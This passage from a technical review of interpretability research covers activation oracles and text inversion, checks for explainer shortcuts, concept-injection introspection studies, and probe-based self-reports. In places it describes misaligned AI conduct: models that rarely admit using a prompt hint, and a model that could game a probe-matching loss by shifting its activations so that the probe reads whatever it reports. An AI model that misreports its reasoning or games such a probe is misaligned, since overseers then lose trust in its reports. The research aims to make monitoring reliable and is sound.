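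They say that if the result held on every task, oracles could still show whether a particular activation contains some piece of information and help audit a model that differs from the oracle. For monitoring, though, oracles would be no more useful than a model that reads the text.

### Recovering the prompt from the activations

The explainer doesn't receive the prompt as text, so the baseline matters only if the explainer can recover the prompt, or enough of it, from the activations. Researchers call this text inversion. To test how well it works, Millicent Li and colleagues trained separate models on 8.8 million web passages to reproduce a text from the target's activations at layer 15.

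Llama reproduced the benchmark's prompts almost word for word when given the activations of every token. Its BLEU score, which measures overlap with the original, was 95.5 out of 100. The best model scored only 13.3 when given a single activation. It usually kept the sentence's structure but lost the details, turning "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" into "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005".

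The researchers then gave these reconstructions and the questions to an ordinary copy of Llama. It averaged 0.64 with the full reconstructions, the same as the decoder. With reconstructions from one activation, it averaged about 0.31, compared with 0.38 for Patchscopes. But Patchscopes had 32 attempts at each question, one for each layer of the explainer, and got credit if any of them contained the answer. With one attempt, it averaged about 0.10.

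A decoder with activations for the whole prompt could therefore reconstruct the prompt and then answer these questions as any chatbot would. The experiment shows that this method would be enough, but it doesn't show that the decoder uses it. The same explanation is weaker for an explainer that receives one activation, because much less of the exact wording seems to be recoverable from a single activation.

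*Activation Oracles* supplies only a single activation in two thirds of its classification examples, because the oracle could solve many of the tasks by text inversion if it received the whole sequence. However, in more than half of all the training examples, the oracle has to predict the tokens before or after the activations it receives, and predicting the earlier tokens trains it directly in text inversion.

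### When target and explainer know different things

A researcher can separate the two sources of knowledge by training the target on facts the explainer wasn't trained on. Millicent Li and colleagues invented 72 people and gave each a country and a favourite food, drink, kind of music, sport and board game. They fine-tuned the target on about 36,000 biographies of these people and interviews with them. They then gave the target only "My name is" and one person's name, and the explainer had to supply the facts about that person.

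The data had three versions. In the original, the facts suit the name, so Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes cricket. In the shuffled version, the researchers reassigned the facts, so he comes from France and likes skiing. In the fantasy version, everything is made up, including the vocabulary, and Gravos Brixuna comes from Veloria and plays Zephyrball. The table gives the share of correct countries.

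| Version | Llama, text only | Llama, LatentQA decoder | Ministral, text only | Ministral, LatentQA decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| Shuffled | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Fantasy | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The decoder would look excellent if it were tested only on the original version, where it easily beats the text-only baseline. It may do better there because it was trained to give short answers, while the baseline often ran past the 20-token limit. The shuffled target had learned different facts, such as that Mohammad Aziz is from France, but 94% of the countries the decoder gave for it matched the original facts. This suggests that the decoder usually inferred a person's country from their name.

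The researchers also tested the reverse mismatch, pairing an explainer that had learned about a fantasy world with an ordinary Llama target that had not. An explainer that reported only the target's knowledge would have scored zero. This one scored between 0.12 and 0.45, depending on the attribute.

#### Other reasons for a low score

The shuffled result is strong evidence that a decoder can substitute its own assumptions for the target's facts. The zeros on the fantasy version are harder to interpret, because a decoder that has never seen the word "Zephyrball" would be unlikely to write it even if the activations pointed to it.

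Millicent Li and colleagues partly tested this in a further experiment. They trained the explainer on biographies from a larger fantasy world, then asked it about people it had not read about. The explainer scored about 0.24 on average, and a linear probe on the target's activations averaged 0.25. They conclude that an explainer may need to share the target's knowledge. That may be true of the vocabulary, but the explainer can't have memorised facts about people missing from its training data, so its correct answers must have come from the activations or from guesses. With at most ten possible answers per attribute, random guessing would be right at least 10% of the time.

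The facts may also have been missing from the activations. When prompted directly, the target for the first fantasy world completed between 50% and 92% of the facts correctly, depending on the attribute, so it had learned most of them. But "My name is Gravos Brixuna" doesn't mention sport, so the target may not have retrieved Zephyrball when processing it. The probe's low score fits this explanation, although a probe trained on 160 people may just be weak. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes between whether a concept is present in an activation and whether an oracle can describe it. A wrong answer alone doesn't show which of the two is missing.

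#### The builders' rerun

*Activation Oracles* repeats the shuffled test with 100 new people because the original data were not public. The shuffled test is a better check than the fantasy one because its answers are familiar words that nobody could guess from a name. For the open models, accuracy rose from about 5% without training to about 14% with the full training mixture. With Claude Haiku 3.5, a small Anthropic model, accuracy reached 35%, but a wider training mixture made no clear difference for that model.

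This suggests that a trained oracle can extract some facts that are in neither the prompt nor its own memory, but misses most of them. Part of the gain on open models may come from answering in a more suitable form.

The paper suggests that the scores were low because the target models' own knowledge was shaky. The target models answered over 80% of open questions about the facts correctly, but only about 55% of yes/no questions, where guessing would give 50%. The paper also tests oracles on models trained to keep a secret word, using prompts that do not contain the word, so text inversion alone can't solve the task.

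### Which results the objection affects

The objection applies most directly when the activations come from a prompt that someone could read. This is the case for LatentQA, much of the evidence for activation oracles, and the topic vectors that Pepper and colleagues used, each of which came from a prompt that named its topic. An adapter that describes such a vector well has recovered the request in the prompt. This is a useful test of reading vectors, but it provides little evidence about what the model did with the request.

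Belinda Li and colleagues tested their explainer on whole activations from web text. An explainer could do well on this test by, for example, recovering the word "Tokyo" and mentioning cities. That might be a good description of what the vector responds to, but it would not show that the explainer had found anything a reader of the text would miss.

An SAE feature, such as the "city names" direction, comes from the SAE's dictionary rather than from one run of the target on one prompt, so the explainer has no prompt to reconstruct. The feature's label summarises passages from many documents, none of which the explainer receives. The main risk is instead that the explainer copies labels from similar features in its training data.

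The nearest-neighbour lookup measures that risk. Its judge score was about three quarters of the trained explainer's, so copying one label per feature could account for much of the explainer's score. But an explainer that combined the labels of several neighbours would still be copying, and it might score higher than the lookup.

An explainer's own knowledge affects its descriptions of SAE features, but this is less of a problem when the explainer started as a copy of the target. If a direction stands for cities in the copy, it almost certainly stands for cities in the target too. But if someone later fine-tuned the target in a way that changed the direction's meaning, an explainer based on the old model might keep giving the old description, just as the decoder kept placing Mohammad Aziz in Pakistan.

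The prompt doesn't contain the patching labels either, but explainers predicted them almost as well without the patched activation.

### The checks a careful study runs

No single check rules out all of these shortcuts. The table lists six that together cover most of them.

| Check | What the researcher does | What failing it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Text-only baseline | Give the same model the prompt and question without activations | If scores match, the test does not require activations |
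| Inversion baseline | Reconstruct the prompt from the activations and answer from the reconstruction | If scores match, recovering the prompt would be enough |
| Mismatched knowledge | Teach the target facts that the explainer lacks, or the reverse | If the explainer gives its own facts, its answers are not reliable reports about the target |
| Shuffled or zero vectors | Supply an activation from another prompt, or a vector of zeros | If the description stays the same, it comes from the question or from habits learned in training |
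| Nearest neighbour | Return the label of the most similar training vector | If scores match, the explainer may only be copying labels |
| Causal test | Change what the description names and measure the effect | If nothing happens, the description is wrong or names something with no effect in that test |

A baseline should have as many attempts as the explainer, because repeated guesses can be right without any information from the activations. In the shuffled version of the invented people, Patchscopes named the right board game 27% of the time. Millicent Li and colleagues gave an ordinary Llama the same number of attempts with no activations, and it was right 19% of the time, since there are only so many popular board games to guess.

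The decoder can also take its answer from the question instead of the activations. After the target had read about the New Zealand coin, the researchers told the decoder that the official currency must be the shekel, and it agreed. Giving the decoder a vector of zeros in place of the activations would help expose this failure. This test can also expose habits from training. For example, one adapter's bias made the model describe a Russian composer when the input was empty.

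#### Choosing the wrong vector to swap in

A shuffled vector from an unrelated text makes for an easy test. If the original is about lending books and the replacement is about football, even a vague description will change. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, use pairs that are much harder to tell apart, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". A judge model reads one description and answers a question about the first text, such as who lent the book. The score is

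$$\log \frac{p(y \mid z_{\text{matched}})}{p(y \mid z_{\text{hard}})}$$

where $y$ is the correct answer, $z_{\text{matched}}$ describes the activation from the right text, and $z_{\text{hard}}$ describes the one from its near twin. A description that mentions only the loan of a book scores zero. The score can rise because the first description became more helpful or because the second became more misleading, so Lek and colleagues also compare both with the judge's answer when it has no description.

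For natural language autoencoders, the score rose from between 0.6 and 1.1 at the start of the main training to between 1.2 and 2.4 within a few hundred updates, even as the descriptions included more unsupported claims.

Bauer and colleagues include a related test in AObench, a set of evaluations they released for activation oracles. They take activations for identical tokens in different contexts and check whether the oracle's answers differ. This rules out an oracle that merely recognises the tokens, but it doesn't rule out text inversion. In the patching prompts, for example, the activation for "Egypt" depends on whether the prompt began with Paris or Rome. An oracle could recover that earlier word and pass the test while finding only what is already in the prompt.

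Checking a description against the source text has the opposite weakness. Lek and colleagues split each description into separate claims and count a claim as unsupported if the text neither states nor implies it. This works well for catching invented names, but if the target had recalled Alice's country and the explainer reported it correctly, that claim would also count as unsupported. The check therefore penalises an explainer for reporting some of the information that Millicent Li and colleagues most want it to find.

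#### Testing causes

Among common methods for checking descriptions of SAE features, generation scoring is the closest to a causal test. It tests what makes a feature activate, but testing a claim about the activation's effects requires intervening in the target model. Suppose an explainer describes an activation for "Paris" as representing the country France. A researcher could insert that activation into the target's run on a prompt asking which country Rome is in, and see whether the answer changes from "Italy" to "France". If it doesn't, the description may still be true of the activation, but the target didn't use that information for that prompt.

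Millicent Li and colleagues suggest another test, which needs no invented people. It would use prompts that the target and the explainer answer differently, and check whether the explainer's answer changes when it receives the target's activations. If the answer changed to match the target's, neither the prompt nor the explainer's own training would easily account for the change. They also suggest using facts found only in the target's training data because that data runs to a later date than the explainer's.

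#### Training against the shortcut

Bauer and colleagues accept that text inversion makes oracles hard to evaluate, and they have tried to make it less useful during training. They think the LatentQA questions rewarded little besides text inversion, so they replaced them. In the new method, Claude Sonnet 4.6 splits a piece of the target's written reasoning in two and writes a question about the second part. The question should be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations. Nobody measures what the activations contain, so the method relies on Claude's guess.

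Changing only this dataset raised the oracle's chance-adjusted average on AObench from 0.244 to 0.310. The other changes, which included supplying activations from several layers, raised it further to 0.435. AObench is designed to resist text inversion, but some of its tasks do so better than others, so we can't tell from the average how much of the gain came from reading the activations better.

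One of the direct comparisons with a text-only model did favour the oracle. The task was to explain why Qwen3-8B was about to backtrack on a step in its reasoning. The original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 when given only the last activation and 2.10 when given the last fifty. Qwen itself, given the full text, scored between those two, and the oracle matched its score with about twenty activations. This is a single task, and a language model graded the answers.

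Linear probes were a stricter comparison. The oracles that Bauer and colleagues trained for specific tasks consistently matched the probes but never clearly beat them. This is a respectable result, since a probe has no world knowledge to draw on. It also means that when the question is known in advance and examples can be labeled, a probe may work as well as an oracle, with much less risk of made-up details.

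## Training a model to report states of its own forward pass

The explainers described so far receive a vector and answer a question about it. Noticing something about its own processing is harder for a model. Researchers test this with concept injection, in which they add a known vector during a forward pass (one run of the network over a text) and ask the model whether anything unusual happened. The text is the same with and without the vector, so the model can't infer the answer from the prompt, as an explainer of ordinary activations often can.

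### What models notice without training

Lindsey tells the model in the prompt that researchers can inject "thoughts" and asks whether it detects one and what it is about. Lindsey derived the vectors from 50 random words, using almost the same method as for the Wikipedia topic vectors. An answer counts as a success only if it is coherent, names the right concept, and reports an injected thought before mentioning that concept.

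Claude Opus 4.1 failed on most trials with an injection, but it never claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials without one. It usually reported nothing when the vector was weak, and the concept dominated its answer when the vector was strong. Sometimes the model denied detecting a thought even though the vector affected its answer. After an injection of "ocean", for example, it added to its denial that the ocean remained calm.

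Injecting a vector for "bread" might push the model towards writing about bread, and claiming to have detected a thought about bread is an easy way to do that. Lindsey therefore tried a prompt that let the model talk about any concept if it detected nothing. Opus 4.1 still detected the injection in 18% of 50 trials, close to its usual 20%.

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, removed the vector before asking the question. They injected it into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only while the model processed the first exchange of a conversation, so a correct answer had to rely on what the model had stored from that exchange. By default, the injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the prompt included a document explaining how a model might access its earlier states, the injection raised it from 0.8% to 39.9%.

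Applying the model's output step to its intermediate layers, a technique called the logit lens, showed that "yes" came close to 100% around layers 58 to 62 of 64 after an injection, then fell sharply in the last two or three layers. Much of the information was present in the model but did not reach the answer. It is hard to predict which prompt will work best. The same document reduced accuracy in Llama-3.3-70B from 75.2% to 37.9%, and the best result for Qwen, 84%, came from a vague question with meaningless filler text.

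### The bias towards "yes"

An injection can also make a model say "yes" regardless of the question. Lindsey checked this in Opus 4.1 with unrelated questions whose answer is "no" and found no increase in "yes" answers. Smaller models can fail the same check. Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, measured how far an injection moved Llama-3.1-8B towards "yes":

$$\Delta = \big[\mathrm{logit}(\text{Yes}) - \mathrm{logit}(\text{No})\big]_{\text{injected}} - \big[\mathrm{logit}(\text{Yes}) - \mathrm{logit}(\text{No})\big]_{\text{baseline}}$$

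where a logit is the score a model gives to a possible next token before it converts the scores to probabilities. They computed $\Delta$ for the question about an injected thought and for questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two values were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.999. The average difference was −0.006 logits, so nothing remained that could count as detection. (An appendix to the paper takes a correlation of 0.999 as evidence of real sensitivity to the injection, but the main text's reading is the one that makes sense.)

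A model can pass such a check and still be biased, because the bias may appear only for questions that resemble the one about injections. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found little general bias in Qwen3-235B. But at many layers, the model was as likely to report that another model had received an injection as that it had received one itself. At one setting where this problem was small, 29% of the time the model reported feeling as though it had hands, and 16.3% of the time it reported that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Its detection rate for its own injections was higher than either, so some real detection probably remains after these controls, but less than the raw rate suggests.

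### Training a model to locate the change

Hahami and colleagues ask the model where a concept was injected instead of asking a yes-or-no question. The prompt lists ten numbered sentences, the experimenter adds a concept vector to the activations for the words of one sentence, and the model has to give that sentence's number. Even if the injection makes the model more likely to say "yes", that doesn't favour any number. The experimenter also moves the injection through all ten positions, so a model that always answers "1" scores only 10%.

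Their method, Introspection Fine-Tuning, trains a LoRA adapter on this task with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p_\theta(i \mid \text{prompt})$$

where $i$ is the number of the altered sentence and $\theta$ stands for the weights of the model, which reads the prompt while the vector is active. The model under test and the model that answers are therefore the same. Training varies the layer, the strength and the concept. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over layers and strengths. In the second task, which was not part of the training, two sentences receive the same vector at different strengths and the model has to pick the stronger one.

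| Model | Location, before | Location, after | Strength, before | Strength, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.6 | 60.6 | 30.2 | 47.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 14.4 | 34.7 | 41.6 | 42.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.8 | 28.3 | 44.1 | 48.1 |
| Guessing | 10 | 10 | 50 | 50 |

The smallest model gained the most. The larger two already located every injection correctly at their best layer and strength, so training mainly widened the range of settings in which they succeed. Varying the layer during training mattered a lot, since the 1B model reached only 28.2% when training always used layer 3. It reached only 14.9% when trained on random vectors instead of concepts. The 8B model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell slightly, from 69.6% to 67.7%.

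The paper claims that the skill transfers to comparing strengths, because accuracy rose from 30.2% to 52.2% in a variant that also trained the 1B model to name the concept. But 52.2% is barely better than guessing, since each pair of sentences appears twice with the strengths swapped, and a model that always gave the same answer would score 50%. The untrained 1B model must have picked the weaker injection more often than the stronger one, and training may have done little more than remove that tendency. At its best setting the trained model reached 100%, up from 49.9%, but this is the maximum over many settings, and the untrained 3B and 8B models also reached 100%.

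Every training example also contained an injection, and each answer began by saying so. A model trained this way has not been trained to report that there was no injection.

#### How much the location task requires

Locating an injection may not take much introspection. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) injected a vector four times as long as a typical activation into OLMo 3 32B's activations on one of nine sentences. They then trained a linear probe to identify the altered sentence from the activation at the last token of the prompt.

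After 8.4 billion tokens, very early in training, the probe was right 98.3% of the time, while the model was at chance, 11.1%. After pretraining and some further training, but before the model had learned to act as an assistant, the probe reached 99.1% and the model 89.6%. Even at step zero, when the weights were random, the probe was right 37.2% of the time. Attention carries some trace of the altered sentence to later tokens even in an untrained network.

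A model that locates an injection may therefore only be reporting a signal that was easy to read. Rubin and colleagues do not show that the model uses the same signal as the probe, but their result makes success at this task weak evidence that a model could describe, say, how it reached a diagnosis. Failure is also weak evidence, because when they moved the injection from layer 0 to layer 6, the model's accuracy dropped to 37.7% while the probe still scored 83.1%.

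### Training a model to detect and name the concept

In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven models on the original question. In half of the detection examples, the model had to name an injected concept. In another quarter, the prompt suggested a different concept from the injected one. The rest contained either a random vector or no vector, and the model had to deny detecting a concept. On 121 new concepts, the best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of injections, up from 7.9% before training, and named the concept in 71.2% of trials. Llama 3 8B detected only 43.3% of injections. No model gave a false positive on the trials without a vector.

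The trained models did much better than Opus 4.1 did without training, but they learned to detect something quite specific. The researchers tested them on new vectors built with other methods and scaled to the same length as the training vectors. Detection rates were between 64% and 96% for vectors that pointed in roughly the same direction as the training vectors (a cosine similarity of about 0.7 or more), and at most 9% for those with a similarity below 0.3. A model trained this way may well miss an unusual state that doesn't resemble its training vectors.

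Training also damaged some models. Gemma 2 9B's score on grade-school mathematics problems fell from 82.8% to 13.0%. Scaling the adapter down by a tenth preserved detection but raised the mathematics score only to 33.2%. In Qwen 2.5 32B, compliance with harmful requests rose from 1% to 23% without any injection, although half of the training data was ordinary instructions meant to preserve the model's general abilities.

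Detecting a vector did not help the models resist it either. When the researchers injected vectors that pushed towards a wrong answer, the trained Gemma gave that answer 39.6% of the time, compared with 14.1% before training. This is partly because strong vectors made untrained models write gibberish, while the trained models still wrote fluently and gave the wrong answer.

### Where detection comes from

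*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies how models detect injections without being trained to, mostly in Gemma 3 27B. With Lindsey's prompt and two variants of it, the model detected a moderate share of injections and produced no false positives. It did produce false positives with less careful prompts, such as one that asked only whether it noticed anything unusual.

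The base version of Gemma, which had only been pretrained, reported detecting a thought on about 40% of trials, whether or not there was one. OLMo-3.1-32B has public versions from each later stage of training, so the researchers could see when this changes. After supervised fine-tuning on example answers, the model's detection rate was 11.5 percentage points lower than its false positive rate. After direct preference optimisation on pairs of better and worse answers, the detection rate was 9.8 points higher than the false positive rate.

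They then repeated the stage themselves with 5,000 preference pairs. Training on the pairs gave a lead of 14.4 points, training on only the better answers gave −13.5, and shuffling the pairs gave almost zero. The lead seems to depend on the contrast between good and bad answers rather than on the subject of the pairs, since every type of data they tried worked to some extent.

This seems to conflict with Rubin and colleagues' finding that a base model can locate injections, but their task always includes an injection. Preference training may mostly teach a model to say "no" when there is nothing to report.

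The internal mechanism fits that reading. Macar and colleagues found features, which they call gates, that promote the answer "no" and are most active when there is no injection. Many other features, each sensitive to a different kind of vector, suppress the gates. When the researchers reset the gates to their values from a run without an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. Removing the direction associated with refusing requests raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% at a lower injection strength, with 7.3% false positives. Training a model to deny having thoughts apparently also makes it deny injected ones.

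#### A single trained vector

They also froze the model and trained one bias vector, which is added at one layer on every run. The training examples covered 400 concepts, and the right answer was either a sentence naming the injected concept or a denial. On 100 new concepts, the detection rate rose by 74.7 percentage points and the rate of both detecting and correctly naming the concept rose by 54.7 points, with no false positives.

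This vector is the same on every trial, like the bias in Pepper and colleagues' adapter, so the model must already compute whether there was an injection and what it was. Macar and colleagues think the vector mainly makes the model more assertive when it has something to report. If so, a large part of "training introspection" is getting a model to report what it already computes, which would explain why so few parameters are enough.

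### Noticing without naming

A model may detect an injected concept without being able to identify it. Lederman and Mahowald injected 821 concepts into Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Qwen detected up to 53.9% of injections, depending on the layer, but named the right concept at most 13.9% of the time at any layer. Its 4,733 wrong guesses were hardly ever related to the injected concept, and 74.8% of them were "apple".

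When the model did name the right concept, the vector may simply have pushed the word into the answer, as in the earlier example of "love". Lederman and Mahowald tested this by stopping the injection at the end of the prompt, and correct naming fell sharply. In another test, they made the model say the concept's name before the question. Naming improved more than detection, which suggests that the two depend on different processes.

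Other results suggest that models do have some information about which concept was injected. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues had Qwen choose the concept from a list of nine after the injection had ended. Under their best conditions, it nearly always recognised "programming" but never "cats" or "bread". The models trained by Fonseca Rivera and Africa named most concepts, including ones they had not seen in training, though the vector was still being injected when they began to answer.

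In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave models a choice between ten positions and "none", which combines the location task with the option of reporting nothing. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over six ways of labelling the positions.

| Model | Right position, with injection | "None", without injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54.5 | 89.4 |
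| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.3 | 62.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66.0 | 87.8 |

These are good scores for small models without training, but the 100 test concepts came from the 300 that had worked best in a search through each model's vocabulary. False positives were common with some labels. When the digits were in random order, Llama correctly answered "none" on only 13.3% of the trials without an injection.

Zou and colleagues identified two groups of attention heads, the units that move information between tokens. The first group affects whether the model reports a position at all, and the second affects which position it reports. When they reset the first group to its values from a run without an injection, the model mostly answered "none", even though the second group still had the location. When the two groups received values from injections at different positions, the answer usually matched the second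 group's position.

They use these results to argue that the task meets Lindsey's four criteria. The experimenter can check accuracy directly, and the report is grounded because changing the injection changes it. Only the first token of the answer counts, so the model can't infer anything from its own output. The fourth criterion requires the model to represent the state before reporting it. As evidence, they cite the first group of heads, which can block a report even when the location is available, so the report isn't a direct translation of the injected vector into a number. This rules out the simplest mechanism, but a mechanism that only relays the information and can be switched on or off would also meet the criterion.

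#### Is it a general anomaly detector?

These models made no more reports when given random vectors of the same length than when given no vector. Zou and colleagues take this as evidence against a general anomaly detector, whereas Lederman and Mahowald think their models detect that something is unusual without identifying what it is. The two views may be compatible, since a detector could respond only to vectors that resemble concepts and still not identify the concept.

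The evidence on random vectors is mixed. Opus 4.1 detected them in 9 of 100 trials, and only when they were longer than the usual concept vectors. In Rubin and colleagues' experiment at layer 6, OLMo located random vectors 32.6% of the time and concepts 42.8%, both far above chance. But OLMo had to name a sentence, while the models in Zou and colleagues' study could answer "none". Zou and colleagues also chose the layer and strength that worked best for concepts. A random vector may leave information the model can use, even when the model doesn't report the vector.

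### Probes as a source of right answers

In ordinary use, a model's internal states arise without injected vectors. To grade a model's report of such a state, a researcher has to measure the state, usually with a probe.

Injection studies already use probes to check that an injection leaves a trace in the activations, since a model can't report one that doesn't. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) trained a probe on activations from Qwen2.5-7B that identified the intervention with 95.8% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. Ferrara also trained a LoRA adapter to report interventions, to confirm that the test could detect a model capable of reporting them. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), which found that models do not report injected pain states, includes a similar check. Its adapter learned to name the injected condition from conversations whose text was the same in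 every condition, so it could only get the answer from the activations.

Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, compared probes with numeric self-ratings in eight models of 1 to 27 billion parameters. They built probes for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity. To get the wellbeing probe, for example, they told a model to act happy or sad and took the direction $v$ that separated the two sets of activations. The probe's reading for an activation $h$ is $h \cdot v$. Adding the direction to a model's activations shifted its writing as expected, so the probes capture something relevant.

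After each turn in 100 conversations, the researchers asked the model to rate its state from 0 to 9. They took as its rating the average of the digits, weighted by the probability the model gave each. They read the probe twice, once over the reply before the question and once at the token where the answer begins.

The ratings were only weakly related to the model's state before the question. There was a significant positive association in 13 of the 32 combinations of model and state, and in those the probe readings explained 2.0% of the variation in ratings. During the conversations, the probe readings for wellbeing, interest and focus fell on average, while the ratings rose.

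The association was stronger at the start of the answer, where the probe explained 13.6% of the variation in the combinations where it was significant. But by then the question had changed the state, moving the reading by a median of 3.1 standard deviations compared with the same point after an ordinary user message. A question about the length of the previous reply moved it just as far. All of these questions asked for a bare number, so some of the shift may come from preparing to write a digit instead of a sentence.

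The ratings were also not specific. A rating was more closely associated with its own probe than with each of the other three in only 9 of the 32 combinations. In Llama 8B, the wellbeing rating had an association of 0.77 with the interest probe and 0.10 with the wellbeing probe. Ratings from larger models were no more specific.

Adding a probe's direction to the activations changed the rating by 0.9 to 2.1 points on average, so the models use these directions when they answer. Martorell and Bianchi admit that the probes may measure the emotion a reply expresses rather than a separate internal state. But a rating is of little use as a measurement if it doesn't match even the mood of the model's last reply.

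### Training reports on probe readings

One possible fix is to train the model to give the rating that matches the probe, but such training still seems to be rare. Ji-An Li and others did something similar without changing any weights. They showed a model texts labelled according to a reading of its activations, then had it predict the labels of new texts. Singh and colleagues tested a probe that used only the model's input vectors, before any layer had processed them. For labels based on the main directions of variation in the activations, the probe did at least as well as the model, so the model may have predicted these labels from the words alone.

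In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained models to report measured values such as the activation of a single neuron. Ordinary fine-tuning led to what they call causal bypass, in which the report depends on something correlated with the value but not on the value itself. For example, if the neuron is active on city names, a model can learn to report a high value whenever the text mentions Paris, and it will still do so after someone sets the neuron to zero.

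One solution is to change an internal value during training and use the changed value as the right answer, so the model can't infer the answer from the text alone. Models trained this way reported both natural and changed values more accurately, especially on unfamiliar kinds of text. Changing the value is easy for a neuron but harder for a state like wellbeing, because nobody knows exactly what to change.

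#### When training changes what the probe reads

A probe is fitted to the activations of one version of a model. Suppose training reduces the gap between a rating $r_\theta$ and the probe reading on the same model's activations $h_\theta$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \big(r_\theta - h_\theta \cdot v\big)^2$$

The model's rating and the probe's reading both depend on the weights $\theta$. The model can lower the loss by making its rating follow the reading, as intended, or by changing its activations so that the reading follows the rating. A model that always answers "7" would get a perfect score if its activations always gave a reading of 7. The reading would then match the report, but the probe would no longer measure the state it was built to measure.

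Taking the readings from a frozen copy of the original model removes this second route. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) does this while training Gemma 3 12B to correct its own factual errors. The model proposes a retraction or correction, probes on the frozen model's activations estimate whether it resolves the error, and this estimate forms part of the reward for reinforcement learning. The full system, which also uses probes to find errors while the model is answering, made false claims 58% less likely. The model learns to correct claims about the world rather than describe its own state, but the same precaution would work for self-reports.

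However, a frozen copy supplies only the state the original model would have been in. If training changes the model much, its reports may describe the copy correctly but no longer describe the trained model. The damage to Gemma 2 9B's mathematical ability suggests that training on self-reports can change a model a lot. Researchers could check for such changes by fitting a new probe after training and comparing it with the old one, or by testing whether the old direction still has the same effect on the model's writing.

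## Training a model to say which part of a prompt decided its answer

To find out whether a sentence in a prompt affected a model's answer, a researcher can delete the sentence, run the model again and compare the two answers. This requires no access to activations, and the result can serve as a training label, just as the result of a patching experiment can.

### What a deletion label records

Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of Australia and offers A. Sydney, B. Melbourne, C. Canberra and D. Perth. Below the options, the experimenter has added "Hint: The answer is A". A model that would choose C on its own could behave in several ways, depending on the hint and on whether it gives in:

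| Hint | Answer with the hint | Answer without it | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | C | would change to C |
| A | C | C | would remain unchanged from C |
| C | C | C | would remain unchanged from C |

In symbols, with $x$ the whole prompt and $\tilde{x}$ the hint, the two answers are

$$y = \mathcal{M}(x), \qquad y' = \mathcal{M}(x \setminus \tilde{x})$$

and the label reports whether $y$ and $y'$ differ, and what $y'$ is. The letter in the label is always the answer without the hint.

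A label like this is easy to check, but it can miss some of a hint's influence. If it compares only the model's most likely answers, a hint that raises the probability of "A" from 5% to 45% still gets the label "unchanged" as long as "C" stays ahead. Deleting one thing at a time can also miss a cause. If the prompt contained two hints for "A" and either would have been enough, removing one would not change the answer.

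### Predicting the effect of a hint

Li and colleagues made such labels from MMLU questions, with a random letter as the hint. The explainer is given the question and the hint, but not the target's answer, and must predict how that answer would change without the hint. Each target had 12,642 training questions and 1,395 test questions. The measures are the same as for patching.

| Target | Explainer | Exact match | Has-changed F1 | Content match |
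|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | 83.4 | 87.0 | 90.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 58.1 | 70.5 | 71.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9 | 44.4 | 35.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 63.8 | 74.2 | 75.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | 56.7 | 71.3 | 67.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 8.1 | 33.4 | 15.5 |

Untrained Qwen predicted a change only 8.6% of the time, although its answer changed on two thirds of the questions. This fits earlier findings that models rarely report using a hint. But its score of 8.9% for exactly right predictions may understate how well it did. On the third of the questions where its answer stayed the same, it named the right letter 96.4% of the time. Since it hardly ever predicted a change, it should have got well over 20% of all the questions exactly right. It may have lost points for wording.

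Each trained model explains itself better than the other model explains it, so general skill can't account for the result. The lead in exact match is 25.3 points for Qwen and 7.1 for Llama. The average lead, 16.2 points, is about twice that in the patching experiment.

The difference between the two leads suggests that the advantage comes from predicting what Qwen would answer without the hint. A hint with a random letter should differ from Qwen's own answer about three quarters of the time. Qwen's answer changed on 929 of the 1,395 test questions, or 67%, so Qwen must have followed about nine in ten of the hints that differed from its own answer. An explainer can therefore do well by working out Qwen's answer without the hint and predicting a change whenever the hint differs. As in the patching experiment, this favours a copy of Qwen, because it tends to make the same mistakes.

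Llama's hint was much weaker. It gave the answer to "the previous, unrelated question", a wording that Li and colleagues chose to get enough cases where the answer changed and enough where it didn't. Llama's answer changed on only 518 questions (37%), so it followed about half of the hints that differed from its own answer. An explainer therefore has to predict when Llama follows the hint as well as what Llama would answer without it. On whether the answer changes at all, the copy of Llama scored only slightly higher than Qwen (74.2 against 71.3). The hints differ, so this comparison is rough, but most of the advantage again seems to come from giving the same answers as the target, and little from predicting how easily a hint changes the target's answer.

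### Odd behaviour in ordinary conversations

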